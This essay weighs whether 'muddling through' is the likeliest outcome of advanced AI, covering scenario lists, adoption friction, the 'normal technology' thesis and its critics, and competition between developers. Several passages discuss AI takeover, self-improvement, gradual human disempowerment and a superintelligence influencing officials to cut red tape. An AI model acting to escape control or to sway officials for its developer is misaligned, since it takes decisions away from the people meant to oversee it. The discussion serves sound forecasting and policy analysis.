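# Is muddling through the most likely outcome of advanced AI? The case and the replies

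## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence, "muddling through" means that AI changes society a great deal, governments and firms respond to its harms piecemeal, and the result is neither catastrophe nor a rapid, lasting solution to humanity's main problems. The phrase goes back to a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom on how officials make policy. Some writers think this is the most likely result of advanced AI. Critics reply that AI able to improve itself would quickly end such a period, or that competition between firms and states would gradually erode human control during it.

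AI in December 2026 is strong but uneven. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the day after the announcement. AI has done less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the leading models scored 65% on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are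 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The argument depends on four terms. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use by firms, governments and people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reserve this term for systems that can automate all or nearly all AI research and development; weaker systems already help with code and the design of experiments. If the loop ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence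 explosion, a period of much faster AI progress than before.

### Conditions an observer could check

A forecast that the future will be messy can never fail. To make it fail, one needs a date and some conditions. Take 1 January 2050. An observer on that day could say that the world had muddled through if all of the following held:

- **Large change.** AI has had measurable effects, on a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. (Sarma and colleagues use this test for the onset of societal transformation.)
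- **No catastrophe.** AI has not caused the death of a tenth of humanity within any five-year period, and humans have not permanently lost control over their collective future.
- **No rapid, lasting solution.** No ten-year period has seen AI put an end to extreme poverty, most deaths from disease and large wars.
- **Piecemeal repair.** Societies have answered the harms with separate laws, court rulings, technical patches and company policies, many of which needed revision, and not with one settlement that removed the causes.

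The thresholds are conventions, and someone else could reasonably pick others, as long as they do so before the date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a civilisation-scale disaster, likewise says that anyone who puts a probability on catastrophe should name the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the time span and the evidence.

Three kinds of future sit awkwardly on the border, and the probability of muddling through depends a good deal on where they go.

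Suppose that terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills 30 million people, and that the world recovers and governments tighten the rules on laboratories. Under the conditions above, the world has still muddled through, because the toll is far below a tenth of humanity. A billion deaths would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a disaster's immediate severity from its effect on humanity's long-run potential, and the threshold here is based on severity. One drawback is that "muddling through" is a rather mild name for an outcome with 30 million deaths. A forecaster who cares mainly about extinction would set the threshold higher, and so give muddling through a higher probability while expecting the same events. Forecasters should therefore state, next to the main figure, how much of that probability comes from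 outcomes that include a disaster on this scale.

A negotiated slowdown counts as muddling through if governments or companies agree to limit the pace of frontier development, and the agreement is sometimes broken, lapses and gets renegotiated while existing AI keeps changing the economy. It is then one more partial fix. Muddling through requires both large change and piecemeal repair, which excludes a ban so early and strict that AI never changes much, as well as a single worldwide arrangement that permanently removes the danger. Two people may therefore both give muddling through a 60% probability and still disagree about nearly everything practical, because one expects it only if governments slow AI down and the other expects it either way.

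The hardest case is the slow loss of human influence, which writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment. AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government without a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that gradual institutional change could permanently deprive people of meaningful agency without a catastrophe. This stops counting as muddling through once nobody can reverse it. An observer could look for recent cases in which a court, a legislature or an electorate withdrew or rebuilt an AI system that a major institution depended on, against the wishes of those who profited from it. If such cases had stopped everywhere, people would probably have lost control. But the years before that point would look exactly like muddling through, so a judgement in 2050 that humanity had muddled through would be provisional.

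The probability of this border case is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that a smooth decline of human influence is less likely than a path with branches and reversals, because societies have so far often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves. The argument rests on social mechanisms and historical analogies, and it allows for sudden political or technical shocks. It is more about how smooth the decline would be than about where it would end.

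### Most likely, median, and more likely than not

Calling muddling through the most likely, or modal, outcome means only that it has a higher probability than any other outcome on a given list. On a long list, that probability can be 30% or less. A majority claim is stronger because it gives an outcome more than an even chance. The median applies only to outcomes that can be ordered, such as by date or from worst to best, and is the point where the running total of probability passes 50%.

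The mode and the median of a forecast arrival date often differ, because a technology can arrive decades late but only a few years early. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is then 2027 and the median is 2030.

Press coverage of AI forecasts has sometimes confused the most likely year with the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known author, already had a median of 2028 for the intelligence explosion. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because that was still his modal (single most likely) year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Several newspapers, including the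 Guardian and the Independent, later compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians and reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project objected to the comparison in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than the headlines implied.

Muddling through lies between the extremes, but that is no evidence that it will happen. Suppose someone gives catastrophe 40%, muddling through 15% and a rapid solution of humanity's problems 45%. Muddling through is then the median outcome, because the running total from worst to best passes 50% there, but it is also the least likely of the three.

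### How the list decides the winner

The best-known list of AI futures comes from two computer scientists, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe these:

- **AI-Fizzle.** Progress runs out of steam. AI still matters, but it disappoints, rather as nuclear power did.
- **Futurama.** AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, remains a tool in human hands, and does much more good than harm.
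- **AI-Dystopia.** The technology is about the same as in Futurama, but it serves surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite.
- **Singularia.** AI improves itself beyond human reach and treats people as a benevolent god would.
- **Paperclipalypse.** AI improves itself beyond human reach and humanity dies out, because the AI is hostile or merely indifferent.

Aaronson and Barak modelled the list on five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995 for an open question in complexity theory. Impagliazzo's worlds matched mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so exactly one of them had to be true, but this isn't guaranteed for the AI worlds. Aaronson and Barak give no probabilities, concentrate on extreme cases, and allow for mixtures and for a shift from one world to another. Muddling through is one of the mixtures, and includes most of Futurama and much of AI-Dystopia,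 but not an irreversible tyranny.

A forecaster might, for example, assign 10% to AI-Fizzle, 24% to Futurama, 20% to AI-Dystopia, 27% to Singularia and 19% to Paperclipalypse. For simplicity, muddling through here means either Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

| How the forecaster draws the list | Probabilities | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all five worlds apart | 10, 24, 20, 27, 19 | Singularia, 27% |
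| Merge Futurama and AI-Dystopia | Fizzle 10, muddling through 44, Singularia 27, Paperclipalypse 19 | Muddling through, 44% |
| Also merge Singularia and Paperclipalypse | Fizzle 10, muddling through 44, superintelligence 46 | Superintelligence, 46% |
| Split the middle again, keep superintelligence whole | Fizzle 10, Futurama 24, AI-Dystopia 20, superintelligence 46 | Superintelligence, 46% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. Muddling through is the most likely outcome when the two middle worlds are combined, but not when the two superintelligent worlds are combined as well or when the middle is split again. Adding AI-Fizzle to the middle would raise the total to 54%, a majority, but muddling through would then no longer require AI to change society a great deal.

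Real forecasts follow the same pattern. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a small play-money market, had Singularia ahead of Futurama by 38% to 36% in one snapshot, while the three worlds in which civilisation recognisably continues totalled 55%. On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), no single world had a majority, but the middle two combined did. The Manifold market is a weak test because its final resolution in 2150 depends on its moderators' opinion.

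One could group the worlds by their technical assumptions. Futurama and AI-Dystopia then belong together, but so do Singularia and Paperclipalypse, and on the numbers above muddling through comes second. The case for merging only Futurama and AI-Dystopia is that people may never agree which of the two they live in, whereas they could easily tell paradise from extinction. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people could describe a given future as Futurama and others as AI-Dystopia, and a reader named Malcolm S complained under their post that the list lacked a world of dramatic change whose overall value remained a matter of opinion. Such disagreement is a decent reason to merge the two, but it concerns how people judge outcomes and doesn't make muddling through more likely. Many published lists have a different purpose. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five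 scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, which the centre chose partly to provoke thought.

Once the conditions and date for muddling through are fixed, a probability of 44% stays 44% however the alternatives are divided, but its rank can change. Calling muddling through the most likely outcome therefore tells a reader little unless the other outcomes are also listed.

### Fast progress and a muddled outcome

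Many scenarios that look like rivals to muddling through describe what AI will be able to do rather than what will happen to society. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present four OECD scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, AI does hours of human work quickly but needs constant checking. If progress slows, AI resembles a useful assistant. If progress continues, AI resembles an expert collaborator and completes many digital tasks that would take a professional a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses humans across cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and found little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

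A stall in AI progress now looks much less plausible. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only a 30% chance. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in 2026.

None of the four scenarios specifies who governs in 2050 or whether anyone has died. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists, when people put it to use in products and workflows, and when society measurably changes. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

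Economists do combine the two beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The survey asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Under that assumption, the median economist expected American output to grow by 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% without it. The median economist also expected only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 62%, and the richest tenth to own 80% of the country's wealth. These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar growth and inequality before. The working paper, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), attributes most of the disagreement among experts to different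 views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and only 5.2% of the variance to different views of the pace of AI.

The survey shows that informed people see no contradiction between fast progress and a muddled outcome, but they could be wrong. It closed in February 2026, and the economists' own 80% ranges for growth under fast progress ran from 1% to 7%. Growth also does not measure whether humans still make the decisions, and the AI that respondents were asked to imagine falls short of superintelligence. Slower progress would not guarantee a muddled outcome either. AI-Dystopia requires no better technology than Futurama, and a government could use that technology to make itself impossible to remove.

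## The case from slow adoption and institutional friction

The most developed argument for muddling through starts from how earlier technologies spread. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both had very large effects. They call AI normal because they expect it to bring change in the same way, over decades, as people and organisations work out how to use it. They also think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

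Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, and that many steps separate a better model from a changed society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, adds that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems themselves, so no system can remove them by improving its own design. Some people had adopted the normal-technology view that summer because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these people had probably misunderstood it, because slow effects did not depend on slow progress, and a breakthrough the next day would not have been evidence against the thesis. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against it either. Such evidence would have to come from hospitals, offices and courts changing faster than expected.

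### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages. For each stage, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk give an example, a kind of measurement and a speed limit.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
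| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Capable models are not yet reliable ones |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each customer | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The limit on invention looks the weakest. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, then stayed with one design, the transformer, for most of the ten years before the essay, even as the number of papers they published doubled at least every two years. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that more research does not necessarily produce more new ideas. But a field can make a lot of progress with one idea, as AI has since they wrote the essay.

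The later limits are more solid. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet a useful legal product, because legal work differs from answering exam questions and buyers expect software to behave consistently. Once a good product exists, people still have to learn what to use it for. Narayanan gave an example in 2025: about a year after "reasoning" models first appeared, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used them on a given day.

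Adaptation takes longest. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan compared it to the electrification of factories. Early attempts brought little advantage, and the large gains came only when owners realised that electricity could power many small, specialised machines. He expects something similar in business software, where developers might one day generate a separate program for each client instead of making thousands of clients adjust to one. He thinks this change in how companies buy software will take decades, however good the models get. Some institutions don't adapt even when everyone can see the drawbacks, as with air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

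The stages also feed back into each other. A self-driving car has to be fairly safe before its developers can collect much data on real roads, and they need that data to make it safer. This loop took over two decades, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow loop in medicine and economic policy, where learning anything new means experimenting on people.

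In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes the example of self-driving cars. He notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He concludes that the two decades reflect how inefficiently the cars learned from data, and that later AI may learn better. He is probably right about learning, but his comparison is weaker when it comes to proving that the cars are safe. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short drive because everyone knows roughly how people fail at driving, while a new kind of driver needs a longer record before anyone can trust it.

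### High-stakes uses

Adoption should be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. They attribute this lag largely to safety, because testers find it harder to predict how a complicated model will behave in every setting.

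Their main example is a tool that the software company Epic sells to hospitals to give early warning of sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme immune reaction to infection that, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Researchers at the University of Michigan later found that it did no better than a coin toss when using only data from before a patient's first tests or treatment. Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

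Hospitals had adopted the tool widely before outside researchers showed how badly it worked. The case is therefore good evidence that accuracy in testing overstates usefulness in practice, but it does little to show that institutions wait for proof. The law also has gaps that can let a mental health chatbot reach millions of people before anyone has shown that it is safe. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, reviews some diagnostic algorithms but not administrative software, wellness apps or many of the systems that advise doctors.

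Adoption is slower where approval is required, but the delay is not enormous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training, while coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release. Even a ten-year delay would not keep the world muddling through until 2050.

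### A median without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to give probabilities. If they order futures by how fast and how drastically AI changes society, their claim means that futures faster than the one they describe are about as likely as slower ones. There could still be a large chance of something much more extreme, and the median need not be the most likely outcome.

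They also do not know what comes after the world their essay describes, in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They declined to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045, because they think such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. Their position is defensible, but readers cannot derive a probability for 2050 from it.

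In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that could prove false. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, and that it will not be better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

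### The November 2026 version, and a bottleneck in numbers

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026) sets out its outlook in four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability and need serious reform. The fourth is that aligning AI is only one of the many kinds of defence society needs against its risks, and that resilience, now the most neglected, should become central.

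The second thesis makes the old argument but relies less on slow invention. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and hardly discussed it. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement, although AI agents failed the team's first tests of open-ended research.

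Proponents illustrate the argument with medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. As an invented example, suppose discovery takes 2 years and trials take 8.

| What changes | Discovery | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Discovery becomes ten times faster | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 0 | 8 | 8 |
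| Trials become twice as fast | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 |

If discovery takes 2 years and trials take 8, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total by only 18%. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall by only 20%, while halving the length of trials would cut it by 40%.

The table shows how long one drug takes to reach the market, not how many drugs get there. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates and hospitals can find the patients and staff to test them all, ten times as many drugs will reach the market, each still after 8.2 years. AI might also pick candidates that fail less often, which would increase the number of new drugs even if trials took just as long. If discovery became ten times faster at the start of 2027, the first drugs to benefit would reach patients in early 2035, almost fifteen years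 before 2050. Friction can therefore keep the world muddling through until 2050 only if it limits how much changes each year as well as delaying the start.

Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often identify a bottleneck and then stop thinking. They ask, for instance, whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and how regulators might work differently. This is in slight tension with their forecast, because the more such reforms succeed, the weaker the friction it depends on. They can answer that reform also happens at human speed, but then the 8 years in the table are partly a political choice, and such choices sometimes change quickly.

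### Why better AI might not fix institutions

The political scientist Henry Farrell attributes slow adoption to conflict. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), he writes that new technology forces changes in the economy and society, and that people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Better user training would not end these fights.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi turn this into an argument about what AI can do at all. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies. All three turn a world too complicated for anyone to grasp into summaries that people can act on, such as a price, a census category or a chatbot's answer. Every summary leaves something out, and some people gain from what is missing. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers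 didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to fight a scheme that looked purely technical.

Farrell and Shalizi think that adding AI to a bureaucracy will solve some problems, aggravate others and create new ones. A bureaucracy has to satisfy many conflicting demands that have no common measure, so no design is best, and a neat fix for one problem can make another much worse. They reject the view, held by some enthusiasts for AI in government, that a bureaucracy is a chain of command whose lower ranks fail to carry out orders, and that obedient, tireless AI would solve the problem. Farrell notes in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026) that their essay draws on Charles Lindblom, who originated the idea of muddling through.

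Conflicting goals are a reason to expect a mess even if AI becomes very capable. Farrell and Shalizi's description of language models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning looked dated within six months, but even a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could not make two incompatible goals compatible. The argument doesn't show that people will remain in charge, however. An administration staffed entirely by AI systems would also face conflicting demands, and could be both messy and beyond human control.

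A messy future could also be a harmful one. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a government that trains its models to avoid awkward subjects may hide problems from its own officials. They cite Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

### The argument from prior odds

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the view that AI will soon transform the world into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after that. He leans towards what he calls responsible AI scepticism, which doesn't depend on a theory of institutions. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast and that machines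 could in principle do whatever human minds do, but doubts that all this will happen so quickly and on such a scale.

Part of the case rests on prior probability. Extreme events are rare, and the three claims together imply that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years. Such a prediction needs unusually good evidence.

How much a low starting probability matters depends on the evidence. Suppose someone gives such a transformation a 2% probability, or odds of 1 to 49, and then sees evidence that is twenty times as likely if the transformation will happen as if it won't. The odds become 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%. The low starting point still has a large effect, but it no longer justifies ignoring the possibility.

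Dan Williams, himself a sceptic, lists some of the evidence against his view. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them concern the speed and scale of change rather than its direction. This concession weakens the case for muddling through more than it may seem to, because his scepticism is about the next few years. It is far less extraordinary to predict a transformation at some point before 2050. If the enthusiasts are right about the direction and wrong only about the date, muddling through may just be a stage before the transformation.

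### Can AI organise its own adoption?

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, IT staff and training, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. Many doctors, lawyers and programmers started using AI without asking their institutions, and Alexander expects the boldest users to set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that access to a tool is not the same as diffusion. Much of what doctors do with AI is mundane, such as transcribing notes, and malpractice law and professional codes still restrain them. Both descriptions seem accurate. Doctors have started using AI, but the hospital has hardly changed how it works, since the same person still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

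Alexander's later argument is stronger. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asks how long it would take to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them. Computers spread slowly partly because each company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. Sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself. The day after a company signed a contract, the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning how to train the staff.

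Small and medium-sized firms employ 60% of the world's workers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists their main obstacles to adopting AI as a lack of technical expertise, inadequate computing infrastructure and the cost of integration. AI that brought its own expertise would remove a good deal of this friction, though it would help less with computing infrastructure. If a firm refused to change, a rival built around AI from the start might take its customers.

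The argument works less well against legal barriers. Alexander calls regulation "a very strong argument" for delay, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability he gives to a gap longer than his median of ten years. He adds that regulation has delayed Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years, and that success in unregulated jobs would provide evidence to persuade regulators elsewhere. But Waymo is only one company, and a taxi service can show within months whether its cars crash. Testing whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes at least five years, unless the regulator accepts a substitute measure, such as a change in a blood test. AI can find patients and write the application faster, but most of the 8 years in the example would remain.

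Surveyed AI researchers expect a much longer gap than Alexander does. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to use, was 2116. The 69-year gap is only weak evidence for friction, because neither date is very reliable. The date for full automation had moved 48 years closer since a survey one year before.

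Even a long gap between AI's capabilities and their adoption would not settle whether muddling through is the most likely outcome. Alexander thinks AI will probably surpass the best human experts before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading. He can therefore accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and law firms and still expect muddling through to end early, because the events he worries about begin elsewhere.

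### Friction inside AI companies

They begin inside the companies that develop AI, where most of the four speed limits hardly apply. The company that invents a method also builds the tool and uses it, so it has no customer to win over. Its engineers are among the most skilled users of AI. Regulation is light, and mistakes by a new research tool usually lead to failed experiments rather than deaths. Alexander concludes that worries about slow diffusion are much weaker there, and he is right about the speed of adoption.

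Tim O'Reilly points to other bottlenecks in the supply of chips, data centres and electricity, all of which take time to build. The arithmetic of the drug example also applies to research, with experiments in place of trials. If a project spends 2 weeks on writing code and 8 on running experiments, AI that codes ten times faster saves less than 2 weeks. Whether AI research follows this pattern depends on computing power and how researchers spend their time, which can't be inferred from the history of electricity.

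Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress inside a company doesn't matter much until the results are used outside it, because benefits and risks come from deployment. But a company that delegates its research to AI has already deployed that AI, which may have access to large amounts of computing power and to the training of its successor. The checks that slow adoption in a hospital do not exist inside the company unless it creates them.

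Once a much more capable system left the company, it would face the ordinary friction of the outside world. Alexander expects superintelligence to help companies overcome this friction too, partly by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion does not quite cover that case, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests, and an official may have good reasons to approve something faster.

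Narayanan told O'Reilly in 2025 that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. He and Kapoor were more cautious in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

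## The case from many developers and repeated partial fixes

One argument for muddling through is that several developers of similar strength will prevent any single company, state or AI system from deciding how things turn out. A company that hands its research over to AI may face few internal checks, but its rivals can still limit its power. If it abuses its position, its customers can leave and governments can turn to its competitors. If its AI gets out of hand, other systems of about the same ability can help find and contain it. On this view, competition makes both a worldwide tyranny and a takeover by one AI less likely.

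*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay whose author works at OpenAI and Harvard, makes a similar case. The author is wary of measures that weaken competition or reserve the best models for a small group, because a few people with far better AI than everyone else could gain a large political advantage. The press and the bodies that oversee government need strong AI too, since a legislature without it could hardly supervise an executive that uses it every day.

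### How close the competitors are

The leading companies are close together. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in late October the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's best scored 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on its release in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and Hong puts the two models together at the top of the index.

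Which model leads also depends on the task. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but Astra leads in scientific research workflows and robotics. Ordinary users would struggle to tell the leaders apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models, scored on a chess-style scale. In March the top four companies were within 25 points of each other, so by the usual chess formula the first company's model would beat the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

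Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. Raschka (2026) measures the delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by taking an open model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. Barry makes the same kind of comparison for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese with American models.

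| Models compared | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best with open weights, against closed models on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight against closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight against closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
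| Chinese against American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

The delay changes from week to week. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle".

The real gap may be larger than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka adds that the companies with closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. This matters for the balance-of-power argument, which is about the strongest systems that exist, including those that only one company's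 staff can use.

Power is also balanced much more evenly among companies than among states. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Competition among three companies in one country offers little protection if the government takes control of all three.

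### What a lead of three months is worth

If AI progress is steady, a three-month lead gives a developer little advantage. Its rival can do the same things three months later, which is too soon for the leader to have reorganised an economy or an army around a slightly better model. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have to use those months to do something its rival could not later undo.

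The same three-month gap would matter a great deal if AI made research much faster. Suppose company B is three months behind company A, and that AI reaches a level at which it makes progress ten times as fast. By the time B reaches that level, A has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. That is about the distance between GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the best models of November 2026. If research became only three times as fast, A would be nine months of progress ahead, and B would be at a disadvantage but could still compete.

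B would still be only three months behind A in calendar time, but for those three months its systems would be poor protection against A's, much as GPT-4o would be against Fable 5.2. If the speed-up grew as the AI improved, the gap in capability would keep widening. It would shrink if B copied A's methods, hired its researchers or stole its model, or if A ran short of chips. A would also have to turn its better AI into power over other people, and some of the friction that slows adoption would slow this too.

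The balance of power is therefore good evidence for muddling through only if progress stays fairly steady. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept every figure in the table and still think one company will end up far ahead.

### More developers, more chances of misuse

Competition can be dangerous even if no developer gets far ahead. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a model that someone then uses to cause a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 3% a year with three developers and about 26% with thirty. The 1% is invented, but it is hard to dispute that having the several strong developers needed for a balance of power also raises the risk of misuse, since one careless developer is enough.

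The number of developers tends to grow because any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Bernardi and colleagues think that supervising ever smaller developers would be impractical and undesirable.

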